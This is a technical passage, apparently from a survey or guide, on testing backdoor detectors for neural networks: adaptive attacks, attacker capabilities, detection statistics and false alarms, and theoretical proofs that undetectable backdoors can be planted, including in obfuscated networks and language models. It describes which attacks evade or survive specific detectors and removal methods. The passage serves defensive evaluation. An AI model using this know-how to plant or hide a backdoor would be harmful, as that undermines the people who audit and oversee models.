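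It also helps to check that the attack can change the detector's score, by increasing the attack's strength until the backdoor stops working. In MM-BD's first test, the target class's margin stood out less as the attack became stronger, which shows that the attack could change the score. If the score hardly changes after the backdoor is gone, the attack has probably failed for technical reasons, and the test provides little evidence that the detector is robust. The tester should try several strengths, because the effect does not always grow with strength. Khilar's last attack greatly weakened the trigger's traces in the early layers at two strengths, but barely affected them at one strength between those two and at one above them.

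As in a sweep, the tester should report each model's ASR and clean accuracy. If the defence retrains the model, the tester also needs a model trained on the same poisoned data without the defence. Otherwise, a trigger that never worked would count as a success for the defence.

The tester should set the attacker's budget in advance and include retries in it. The test should measure both how often the detector catches a single model and how often a dishonest uploader ends up with at least one usable model that passes. If a detector catches 90% of models and the runs are independent, an uploader who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one model past it.

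Ideally, someone other than the detector's designers should carry out the attack, and anyone who changes the detector in response should have it attacked again. No amount of testing can rule out a better attack, and researchers have proved that evasion can always succeed for some kinds of network. A report should therefore state what the attacker tried and failed to do, such as "No attack within 100 hours of computing time escaped detection with an ASR above 90%", rather than call the detector "robust to adaptive attacks". Others can then check the claim and try to beat it.

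## Whether more attacker control makes a harder test

An attacker who controls training can do everything a poisoning-only attacker can, and more. A defence that beats the best attack the stronger attacker could make will therefore also beat the weaker attacker. But some of the training-control attacks that testers usually run are easier to detect or remove than a plain patch, so a tester who runs only those attacks to save time can't conclude that the defence also beats a poisoning-only attacker.

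### When a pass carries over

An uploader who runs the training can add poisoned images to the data and then train in the ordinary way. The result is the same model that a poisoner would have caused. Every poisoning attack is therefore available to the uploader too, which gives this inequality:

lowest detection rate over all training-control attacks ≤ lowest detection rate over all poisoning attacks

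If a detector catches 90% of models even under the uploader's best attack, it catches at least 90% under any poisoning attack. But this inequality compares only the worst case in each group of attacks, so it doesn't show which of two particular attacks is harder to detect.

Xu and colleagues tested the original version of the detector BTI-DBF on 20 CIFAR-10 models per attack, and it flagged none of 20 clean models.

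| Attack | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 of 20 |
| Blend | 0 of 20 |
| WaNet | 7 of 20 |
| Input-aware | 19 of 20 |
| BppAttack | 20 of 20 |

A tester who ran only the input-aware attack and BppAttack, both of which assume control of training, would report a detection rate of 97.5%. The rate for BadNets and Blend, which need only poisoned data, was 12.5%. If the tester added WaNet, the worst case they found would be 35%. But an attacker who controls training can also use Blend, which had a detection rate of 0%, so the actual worst case is 0%.

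The inequality also assumes that the two attackers differ only in their control over training. A poisoner who knows the detector may succeed where an uploader who doesn't know it fails. Someone who intercepts a finished model can edit its weights, which a poisoner can't do, but may lack the access to training data that a poisoner has.

### Backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning removes

The same reversal appears in tests of backdoor removal. Xu and colleagues tried plain fine-tuning for 25 epochs on clean images, using 5% as many images as the training set contains. They compared it with BAN's removal method, which also trains the network to answer correctly while its weights are perturbed.

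| Attack | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning | ASR after BAN's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 1.97% |
| Blend | 100% | 99.99% | 4.10% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.91% |
| Input-aware | 97.88% | 0.46% | 1.48% |
| BppAttack | 99.93% | 4.46% | 2.58% |

On BadNets and Blend, plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 93.9%, while BAN's method left 3.0%. On the three training-control attacks, the averages were 2.0% and 1.7%, so a tester who used only those attacks would conclude that BAN's method was hardly worth using.

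Xu and colleagues' tests on two larger sets of photographs have this gap. They ran only WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack on those sets, and plain fine-tuning brought the ASR below 2% every time. Those results therefore give no reason to prefer BAN's method, although tests with BadNets or Blend might have given one.

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) repeated the comparison with more attacks. These include DFST, which assumes control of training, and DFBA, which edits a model's weights directly. Every attack had a success rate above 90% before fine-tuning.

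| Attack | What the attacker needs | ASR after plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | Poisoned data | 99.61% |
| Adap-Blend | Poisoned data | 98.73% |
| Narcissus | Poisoned data | 92.91% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | Poisoned data | 88.52% |
| AdvDoor | Poisoned data | 68.68% |
| BadNets | Poisoned data | 43.96% |
| DFBA | Control of the weights | 10.10% |
| BppAttack | Control of training | 3.40% |
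| Input-aware | Control of training | 2.16% |
| DFST | Control of training | 2.07% |
| WaNet | Control of training | 0.99% |
| SSDT | Control of training | 0.70% |

Each of the six poisoning attacks survived better than any of the six that need more control. But Grond, a newer attack that also assumes control of training, kept an attack success rate of 94.28%, and five detectors flagged only 0% to 25% of its models. An attacker can therefore use control of training to make a backdoor much harder to find and remove. The older attacks mostly used that control for other purposes, such as making the trigger hard to see or escaping detectors that search for a patch.

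### Why a subtler trigger can be easier to remove

Xu and colleagues suggested that some detectors are weak on BadNets because subtler triggers leave more prominent features inside the network. A slight warp changes the pixels very little, so the network has to amplify that small difference to reach the target class. It can recognise a yellow square without a strong internal response because the square changes the pixels a great deal.

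Xu and Koffas extend this explanation to backdoor removal. They measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added, and found that backdoored networks have some neurons that react far more than any in a clean network. They suggest that pruning and fine-tuning work by weakening these neurons. The measurement requires the trigger, so a defender couldn't use it on a suspect model.

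The amount of poison may also matter. Xu and colleagues altered 5% of the training images for BadNets and Blend but used the default settings for the other attacks, which for WaNet means about 10% plus the images for noise mode. In a separate test, they varied the rate for BadNets and again measured the error using only the features where the backdoor should be. This error is higher when the backdoor is more prominent. It rose from 0.35 at a 5% poisoning rate to 2.06 at 10%, close to the 2.34 they had found for WaNet. BadNets may therefore have looked faint partly because fewer of its training images were poisoned. Xu and colleagues did not report results for plain fine-tuning at the higher rates, which would have helped to settle the question.

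Xu and Koffas state a default poisoning rate of 5% for all attacks, and the contrast remains in their results. This would suggest that the amount of poison isn't the whole explanation, but the two papers share their lead authors and some of their data. For each of the five attacks, both papers report identical figures for BTI-DBF's removal method, to two decimal places. The later paper may have reused some of the earlier paper's models, so the 5% rate might not apply to every model.

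Another possible explanation is that WaNet's noise mode, the input-aware attack and BppAttack all train the network to ignore changes that only resemble the trigger. A backdoor that responds so narrowly might break more easily when fine-tuning shifts the weights. Neither paper tests this, but a tester could by fine-tuning WaNet models trained with and without noise mode.

### The order of difficulty changes

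Attacks don't have a fixed order of difficulty, because results depend on the model's architecture and the attacker's goal. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored Swin transformers, and this time the input-aware attack kept an ASR of 54.63%, while BadNets fell to 44.07%. Plain fine-tuning of a ResNet18 model left WaNet with an ASR of 1.10% when the attacker wanted every image assigned to a single class, but 18.03% when the attacker wanted each class to be mistaken for the next one.

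Even against a single defence, the attack that is hardest to remove can change from one test to another. CLP removes neurons whose output is unusually sensitive to changes in their input. In Xu and Koffas' tests on CIFAR-10, it left BadNets with an attack success rate of 49.02% and WaNet with 2.12%. On photographs from 200 classes, with another architecture, it left BadNets with 64.86% and WaNet with 99.78%. A tester who had dropped WaNet after the CIFAR-10 result, because BadNets seemed harder to remove, would have missed CLP's worse failure in the second test.

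Abad and colleagues also warn that a defence that works in the worst case may fail in simpler ones. Their example is compatibility clustering, which sorts the training data before training begins and left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. The warning is correct, but this example is weak support for it because the defence didn't do well on harder cases either. Averaged over all the attacks, it left an ASR of 55.9% at the lowest poisoning rate and 95.1% at the highest.

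An attack can also look easier to defend against than it is if its ASR was low to begin with. In their data, WaNet's average ASR on CIFAR-100 before any defence was only 34% to 48%, depending on the architecture, while that of BadNets was at least 97%. A defence that did nothing would therefore appear to handle WaNet better than BadNets.

### What a result supports in each direction

In the next table, we assume that the attackers have the same goal, knowledge of the detector and access to the model's inputs.

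| Result of the test | Poisoning-only attackers | Training-control attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The detector catches one poisoning attack | It catches that attack | It catches that attack, but they have many others |
| The detector misses one poisoning attack | They can evade it | They can evade it with the same attack |
| The detector catches one training-control attack | No conclusion, unless they can reproduce the attack | It catches that attack |
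| The detector misses one training-control attack | No conclusion, unless they can reproduce the attack | They can evade it |
| The detector catches the best possible training-control attack | It catches every attack they have | It catches every attack they have |

If a detector misses a poisoner's attack, it will also miss the same attack from an uploader, who can copy it. But a detector that catches a poisoner's attacks may still miss an uploader's. *Neural Cleanse* flagged nearly all BadNets models but none of the input-aware ones, which require control of training. The detectors' failures on Grond don't show that a poisoner could evade them, because Grond also requires control of training.

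Only the last row describes a success that carries over to a whole group of attackers. No experiment can establish that kind of success, because there may always be a better attack.

The table also affects which attacks to include. An uploader doesn't need a clean-label attack to hide wrong labels, but can still use one if the detector misses it. A test for downloaded models should therefore cover several kinds of poisoning attack, including clean-label ones, as well as attacks that use control of training. A test for models that an organisation trained itself can leave out any attack that a poisoner couldn't reproduce.

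### An example: MM-BD and WaNet

Wang and colleagues found that MM-BD caught all ten of their WaNet models, which had an average attack success rate of 96.45%. A company might conclude from this that MM-BD can handle attackers who control training, and therefore poisoners as well.

The result directly supports a much smaller claim, that MM-BD probably detects more than 74% of WaNet models trained this way. A detector with a 74% detection rate would catch all ten models only about 5% of the time.

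The result might also hold for a poisoner who uses WaNet's warp without noise mode, because noise mode targets detectors that search for a trigger and MM-BD does not search for one. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

A perfect score on WaNet doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch backdoors from a weaker attacker who uses a different trigger. In the same paper, MM-BD caught only 23 of 30 models with a one-colour patch and a single source class, an attack that requires only poisoned data. These figures don't prove that the patch is harder to detect than the warp, because if MM-BD caught both kinds of model equally often, all seven misses would still fall among the 30 patch models about 11% of the time.

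The later *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a clean-label attack that needs only poisoned data. MM-BD gave the attacked models a p-value of 0.99, far above the 0.05 threshold. A poisoner can therefore evade MM-BD, and so can an uploader who trains on the same poisoned images. The uploader may not need the compute-intensive extra training that Wang and colleagues used in their adaptive test.

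If MM-BD had instead missed all ten WaNet models, the company would know that an uploader could evade it. Whether a poisoner could also evade it would depend on how much of the data the poisoner supplied, because noise mode requires a large share of it.

The company could accurately report that "MM-BD caught ten of ten WaNet models trained with noise mode on CIFAR-10". To make any claim about poisoners, it would need to test MM-BD against the poisoning attacks its data suppliers could carry out.

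## Setting controls, thresholds and the number of models

Many published detection rates come from only 10 or 20 models, so they are rough estimates. Even a precise rate is hard to use unless you also know how often the detector flags clean models.

### How precise a detection rate is

Testers can show the uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The exact version excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a result at least as high would occur less than 2.5% of the time, or a result at least as low would. For ten detections out of ten, the lowest rate p in the interval satisfies p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p is about 0.69.

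| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 26 of 30 | 86.7% | 69% to 96% |

The single label-smoothed model that MM-BD caught at each poisoning rate therefore rules out almost nothing.

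Readers can easily mistake a standard deviation for this interval. Wang, Xiang and colleagues give MM-BD's result on clean CIFAR-10 models as 86.7±34.0 in their main table. The 34.0 is the standard deviation of 30 yes-or-no results, √(0.867 × 0.133) = 0.34, and it would stay about the same with 3,000 models. The perfect score on clean TinyImageNet models appears as 100.0±0.0, but it came from only ten models, so its interval is 69% to 100%.

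If the intervals of two detectors don't overlap, the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. This can be true even when they overlap. On BadNets models with the ResNet18 architecture, Neural Cleanse caught 20 of 20 and FeatureRE caught 14 of 20. Their intervals overlap, but according to Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts directly, two equally good detectors would differ this much only about 2% of the time. The next table applies the test to several published comparisons. The results for 60 models combine three architectures.

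| Comparison | Results | Chance of such a gap if the true rates were equal |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* and BAN, input-aware attack | 0 of 20, 20 of 20 | Below 0.1% |
| PT-RED and *Neural Cleanse*, noise patch | 4 of 30, 29 of 30 | Below 0.1% |
| *Neural Cleanse* and FeatureRE, BadNets | 56 of 60, 46 of 60 | 2% |
| *Neural Cleanse* and UNICORN, BadNets | 56 of 60, 49 of 60 | 10% |
| *Neural Cleanse* and BAN, Blend | 59 of 60, 55 of 60 | 21% |
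| MM-BD on WaNet and on the input-aware attack | 10 of 10, 8 of 10 | 47% |

The large failures caused by a wrong assumption about the trigger are too big to be explained by chance. Chance could explain *Neural Cleanse*'s lead over BAN on Blend, and its lead over UNICORN on BadNets is uncertain. A reader who makes 20 such comparisons should also expect about one p-value below 0.05 even if the detectors perform equally well.

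When two detectors inspect the same models, counting the models that only one of them caught is a better test than comparing their overall detection rates. This requires results for each model, which papers rarely report. Without them, a tester needs about 200 models per detector to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 80% one.

The intervals cover only the random variation between models trained the same way, not the effect of changing the dataset, architecture or trigger. Even repeating one setting can give very different results. Abad and colleagues ran each of their defences ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, and the remaining ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of them. They recommend reporting the spread over repeated runs as well as the average.

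### What a false alarm rate does to the alarms

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also tested MM-BD on their CIFAR-10 models with p-value thresholds stricter than its usual 0.05. The last column of the table applies their rates to a collection in which 1% of models have backdoors.

| Threshold | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% | 7.5% |
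| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% | 100% |

To see where the 7.5% comes from, take 10,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors. At the 0.05 threshold, MM-BD catches about 91 of the 100 and also flags 11.3% of the 9,900 clean models, or about 1,119. Only 91 of the 1,210 alarms are correct. In general, if a share b of models have backdoors:

share of correct alarms = b × detection rate / (b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

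In a benchmark where half the models have backdoors, the same detector's alarms would be correct 89% of the time. The 1% is an example, because the scans of public hubs did not measure how common such backdoors are. If they are rarer than that, an even smaller share of its alarms will be correct.

A pass is more informative. Among the models MM-BD does not flag, about one in 1,000 has a backdoor, down from one in 100. A company with plenty of similar models to choose from could reject every flagged one, but one that needs a particular model should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

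The 100% in the last row is very uncertain. If it comes from the 30 clean models in the main experiment, zero false alarms are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 11.6%, and at that rate only 6.7% of alarms would be correct. In theory, a threshold of 0.005 should flag 0.5% of clean models, which would make 62% of alarms correct. Thirty models are too few to tell which rate is right. To show that a detector flags fewer than 1% of clean models, a tester would need to run it on nearly 370 of them without a false alarm.

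The 11.3% may be a misprint for 13.3%. The main table implies that MM-BD flagged four of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, which is 13.3%, and no whole number out of 30 gives 11.3%. The detection rate of 91.3% does match the main table, where MM-BD caught 274 of 300 backdoored models. If the correct figure is 13.3%, the share of correct alarms would fall to 6.5%.

Both figures are above the 5% that the threshold should give. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of margins in a ten-class model. That is plausible, but a detector whose false positive rate really is 5% would flag four or more of 30 clean models by chance about 6% of the time.

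### Averages that hide false alarms

Some papers combine accuracy on clean and backdoored models into one figure. Xu and colleagues average 18 results for each detector, covering five attacks and one set of clean models on each of three architectures, so clean models make up a sixth of the average. A detector that flagged every model as backdoored would score 83.3%, higher than UNICORN (78.6%), FeatureRE (72.5%) and Neural Cleanse (60.6%).

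UNICORN does well on this measure partly because it flags so many models. It flagged six of 20 clean ResNet18 models (30%, with an interval of 12% to 54%) and 20 of 60 clean models across the three architectures. Giving clean and backdoored models equal weight changes the ranking of the detectors.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models passed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
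| *Neural Cleanse* | 158 of 300 | 60 of 60 | 76.3% |
| FeatureRE | 211 of 300 | 50 of 60 | 76.8% |
| UNICORN | 243 of 300 | 40 of 60 | 73.8% |
| Improved BTI-DBF | 260 of 300 | 51 of 60 | 85.8% |
| BAN | 290 of 300 | 60 of 60 | 98.3% |

BAN ranks first either way. It flagged none of the 60 clean models, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, if 1% of models had backdoors, only about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

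Equal weights do not suit every user either, so it is best to report the two rates separately. Many papers leave out the second rate. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that most did not discuss how the defence behaves when there is no backdoor.

### Clean models that match the attacked ones

A false positive rate measured on ordinary clean models may not apply to models trained in an unusual way. MM-BD checks whether one class has an exceptionally large margin, which can have causes other than a backdoor. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained clean models on part of CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and more in the "truck" class. MM-BD tolerated a moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. The researchers suspect that uneven class sizes also explain some of the false alarms on road signs, where MM-BD flagged three of 30 clean models.

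Poisoning can itself cause class imbalance. An attacker who relabels stop signs as speed-limit signs and adds them to the data makes the speed-limit class larger. A detector could then appear to find the backdoor when it is only responding to the larger class. To check this, Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a backdoored model on poisoned data with exactly 4,000 images in every class. MM-BD still flagged it, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so class imbalance did not cause the detection in that model.

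The p-value measures how unusual the largest margin is, whatever made it unusual, so a very small p-value does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The clean model deliberately trained to have a large margin got a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, smaller than the backdoored model's.

A matched control is a clean model trained in the same way as the attacked model, but without the step that teaches the backdoor. The table lists some suggested controls.

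| Attacked model | Matched clean model |
|---|---|
| Extra mislabelled images in the target class | As many extra, correctly labelled images in that class |
| WaNet with noise mode | The noise-mode images with their correct labels, but no images that teach the target label |
| High learning rate for 200 epochs | The same learning rate and number of epochs on clean data |
| An extra term in the loss function | The same term, where it still makes sense without a target class |

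If the detector flags the matched clean models as often as the attacked ones, it is responding to the training procedure rather than the backdoor. The clean and attacked models should also have the same architecture, which they did not in MM-BD's WaNet and input-aware tests.

Matched controls do not settle every case, because a clean model can contain something that works like a backdoor. If all the training images of a class share a very regular feature, the network may respond to that feature as strongly as to a trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues call this an "intrinsic" backdoor and say ruling it out is an open problem. They suggest it may explain MM-BD's weaker results on 3D points. An alarm caused by an intrinsic backdoor is false if the user only wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, but it may be a useful warning if the user worries about any easily exploited weakness.

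### Choosing the threshold before the test

A tester who tries several thresholds and reports the best one will usually overstate how well the detector works on new models. MM-BD's threshold of 0.05 avoids this because it is a conventional value that Wang, Xiang and colleagues kept for all their experiments. A threshold of 0.005 looks better in hindsight, but anyone who adopts it because of those results should check it on new clean models.

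A fixed threshold can still be wrong for a particular architecture. Wang, Mei and colleagues measured UNICORN's detection rate only on ResNet18, where the triggers reconstructed from WaNet models worked on 99.95% of images on average. The average was 84.45% on Wide-ResNet34 and 85.93% on EfficientNetB0. Both are below UNICORN's 90% threshold, so UNICORN would probably miss some of the WaNet models with those architectures.

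Comparing two detectors at the same false positive rate is fairer. In the MM-BD paper, ABS flagged two of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models (6.7%) and caught 202 of 300 backdoored ones (67.3%). With a threshold of 0.01, MM-BD also flagged 6.7% of clean models but caught 85.3% of backdoored ones. MM-BD's lead is therefore not just a result of flagging models more readily, although the 6.7% rate is itself uncertain.

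A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve extends this comparison to every threshold by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate. A user who can tolerate few false alarms needs only the left end of the curve. For the all-to-all attack, Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 25% and got 0.2470 out of a possible 0.25. Even an area this large does not show which threshold to choose.

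Abad and colleagues used default settings for every defence they tested. This treated the defences alike, but they acknowledge that it probably made some look worse than they are. They advise researchers either to use defaults for every method, including their own, or to spend the same effort tuning each one.

### Counting only attacks that work

A failed attack should not count against a detector. In Abad and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, Narcissus had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.07% to 0.17%, depending on the architecture, and AdvDoor had an average of 2.7% to 5.9%. Neither attack averaged more than 2% on ImageNet-1K. Testing a detector against these attacks would have been uninformative on either dataset.

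The tester should therefore set a minimum ASR before running the detector, and the natural choice is the attacker's goal in the threat statement. This choice can change the lowest detection rate reported. Wang, Xiang and colleagues summarise MM-BD's results for advanced attacks with an ASR above 80%, and the lowest detection rate among these is eight out of ten. With a minimum of 60%, the clean-label models with an average ASR of 65.1% would also count, and the lowest rate would be six out of ten. With a minimum of 90%, which the road-sign company's attacker needs, the lowest rate would again be eight out of ten.

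The rule should apply to each model's own ASR, not to the average for its group. The tester should report how many models the rule excluded. Excluded models were trained on poisoned data, so they are not clean controls, and an alarm on one should count as neither a success nor a false positive.

### When a reproduction disagrees

Published results for the same detector can differ widely. BTI-DBF's designers reported that it identified the right target class in all 50 BadNets trials on CIFAR-10. When Xu and colleagues ran the original version, it flagged five of 20 BadNets models, or 25%. After they added a penalty on the size of the feature mask, the modified version flagged 18 of 20, or 90%. The 95% confidence intervals are 9% to 49% and 68% to 99%, so chance doesn't explain the improvement.

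The original and the reproduction measured different things. Xu and colleagues counted the models that the detector flagged, which requires deciding whether each model has a backdoor. The reproduction ran 50 trials and took the detector's answer in each to be the class that the altered images most often ended up in. Some class comes first even in a clean model, so this measure involves no such decision and gives no false positive rate. The 50 trials also came from ten backdoored models, each tested five times, so they provide less evidence than 50 separate models would.

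In a third test, reported in *REFINE* (2025), a paper about another backdoor defence, BTI-DBF reconstructed the BadNets trigger well but produced something very different from the real trigger for a blended attack. The blended failure fits Xu and colleagues' result, since the original version flagged none of their 20 Blend models, but the success on BadNets fits the designers' result better. *REFINE* illustrates the reconstructions with example images and gives no detection rate, so it can't settle the disagreement.

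The repair was less clearly useful on other datasets. On TinyImageNet, it raised the number of WaNet models caught from four to six out of ten but lowered the number of input-aware models caught from nine to eight, and both changes could easily be due to chance. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, the original version flagged three of ten clean models and the repaired version flagged none.

UNICORN's false alarms also differ between papers. Its designers reported false alarms on one of 20 clean ResNet18 models, while Xu and colleagues found six in 20. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, but the settings also differed. Xu and colleagues list a mask size of 0.01, while the default limit is 10% of the converted image. In the designers' tests, a 1% limit reduced the similarity between reconstructed and real patch triggers inside the network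 from 0.88 to 0.46. If the two papers measure the mask in the same way, Xu and colleagues used a setting at which UNICORN works poorly.

Before reporting that a rival detector fails, a tester should try to reproduce at least one of its published results with the original code, settings and measure. If that works, the tester can change one thing at a time until the result changes. If it doesn't, the tester should ask the designers for help and publish the results from before and after any fix, as Xu and colleagues did.

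### A checklist for reading a results table

1. Find the number of separately trained models behind each percentage, and work out the interval. Repeated runs on one model do not count as extra models.
2. Check what counts as a detection: flagging the model, or also naming the right target class.
3. Look for the false positive rate and the number of clean models behind it. If the table gives only an average accuracy, work out what a detector that flags everything would score.
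4. Recalculate the share of correct alarms for a realistic share of backdoored models.
5. Check that the clean models had the same architecture, class sizes and training procedure as the attacked ones.
6. Find out who chose the threshold and settings, when, and on which models. Compare detectors at similar false positive rates.
7. Check the ASR of each attack without the defence, and set aside attacks that miss the minimum.
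8. For a rival detector, compare the result with the one its designers published, and look for changed settings or a different measure.
9. Read the lowest detection rate among the attacks in the threat statement before the average, and check how many models it rests on.

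## What has been proved about detection when the attacker trains the model

A proof can rule out a better attack, which experiments can't, but only for the models and detectors that meet its assumptions. Theorists have proved that an attacker who controls training can plant undetectable backdoors in some kinds of network. It is still an open question whether this is also true of the ordinary image classifiers used in most detector tests.

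### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. It compares an honest training procedure, which produces clean models, with an attacker's procedure, which produces backdoored ones. Each backdoored model has a secret key that lets the attacker change the model's answer to any input by slightly altering that input. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of model apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

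For any efficient detector, this means:

detection rate − false positive rate ≈ 0

A detector that flags 5% of clean models would therefore catch about 5% of the backdoored ones. Changing its threshold would raise or lower both rates together, so the user could do as well by flagging models at random.

The definition has two versions, which Goldwasser and colleagues call "black-box" and "white-box" undetectability. The terms describe the detector's access to the model, not the attacker's. In the black-box version, the detector has query access, so it can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as DeBackdoor does. In the white-box version, it has full access, so it can also read the weights, as Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and BAN do.

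### Which networks the proofs cover

If one-way functions exist, an attacker using any training procedure can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find by querying the model. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Searching for more trigger types therefore cannot make an efficient query-based detector catch every dishonest uploader.

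Even someone who has the weights can't efficiently find an input on which this backdoored model and the original differ. Trigger inversion would therefore find only what it would also find in the original model. But Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the mechanism they added to the network, so a detector that looks for unusual structure in the weights might still find it.

A simpler limit is that testing a model on random inputs can miss a rare trigger. If one input in a million activates the backdoor, a tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of activating it at least once. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves lower bounds for rare hidden triggers that hold whatever the trigger looks like.

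The 2022 proofs for full access cover only two types of network, both with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. For networks that use random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. For the other type, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables, a problem known as sparse PCA. With random Fourier features, the attacker can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even a detector that sees the weights, the data and those random numbers can't tell whether the network has a backdoor.

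The 2022 proof does not cover most networks in detector tests, because training changes all of their weights. The proof compares a backdoored model with the distribution of weights in clean models, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody has an exact description of that distribution for such networks. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether the backdoors in their full-access proofs can survive further training.

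There is a proof that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same outputs as before but never changes during further training by gradient descent, the standard method. This would protect a backdoor against fine-tuning, but a user who tried to teach the model something new would notice that it learned nothing.

Researchers have since extended the full-access results to deeper networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its behavior. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a result that holds even if the detector has unlimited computing power. The table compares the conditions.

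| Result | Networks covered | Detectors that fail | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, query access | Any | Efficient ones that use queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Efficient ones | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Obfuscated networks | Efficient ones | The clean models are obfuscated too |
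| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Pre-trained networks with several layers | Efficient ones | Sparse PCA is hard, and the clean model has added noise |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All, up to a small error | The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much |

Obfuscation of this strength is still far too slow for practical use. A user who expected an ordinary network might also be suspicious of an obfuscated one, even if it had no backdoor.

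In Bogdanov and colleagues' result, the first layer compresses n input values into m. The gap between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 values into 100 makes this limit 0.1, so a detector that flags 5% of clean models would catch at most about 15% of backdoored ones, though the omitted factors could make the limit higher.

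Unlike the usual kind, this backdoor lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs that give almost the same output, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images. A detector with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by trying every possibility, but clean networks of this type contain them too, so finding one would not show that a network has a backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 backdoor based on lattice problems, reporting that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than those the key provides. If so, the backdoor is hidden but gives the attacker no special power.

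*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) is the work closest to ordinary practice, but its proof is weaker. It describes a backdoor for modern networks that weight-based defences failed to stop in experiments. It proves undetectability only in an idealised setting. A full proof would probably need a description of trained weights, which is still missing.

### What poisoned labels cannot hide

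The attackers in the full-access proofs tamper with random numbers or weights, which a poisoning-only attacker can't do. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that this difference matters. Kaneko considers a trigger defined by a secret rule and asks whether an attacker can teach a model the rule through poisoned labels alone while making the rule infeasible for a defender to reconstruct.

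If an attacker plants a trigger rule by training on labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises the trigger. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way either. Kaneko tested two rules with secret keys on language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together for the easier rule, and both stayed at chance for the harder one.

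This proof doesn't make poisoned models easy to detect, because the defender needs inputs sorted into those with and without the trigger, which a post-training detector doesn't have. It also excludes attackers who use the secret rule to design the poisoned inputs. But it does identify an advantage that attackers can gain by controlling the random numbers or weights, which is a trigger rule that stays hidden from a defender who has seen many examples of it.

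### When the defender has a suspicious input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a model alone, the defender also receives one input and decides whether it activates a backdoor. They describe this as a game, played with a fixed class of functions such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

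1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean function and the distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. The game draws one input at random from that distribution to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but can differ from the clean function on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which.

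Drawing the trigger at random prevents a trick that would make defence impossible. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose a clean function that answers 1 on the trigger and a "backdoored" one that answers 1 on another input chosen at random. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a function that answers 1 on one input, along with a different input on which it answers 0, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, though, so a defence that succeeds in this game is not guaranteed to work against an attacker who chose a yellow square as the trigger.

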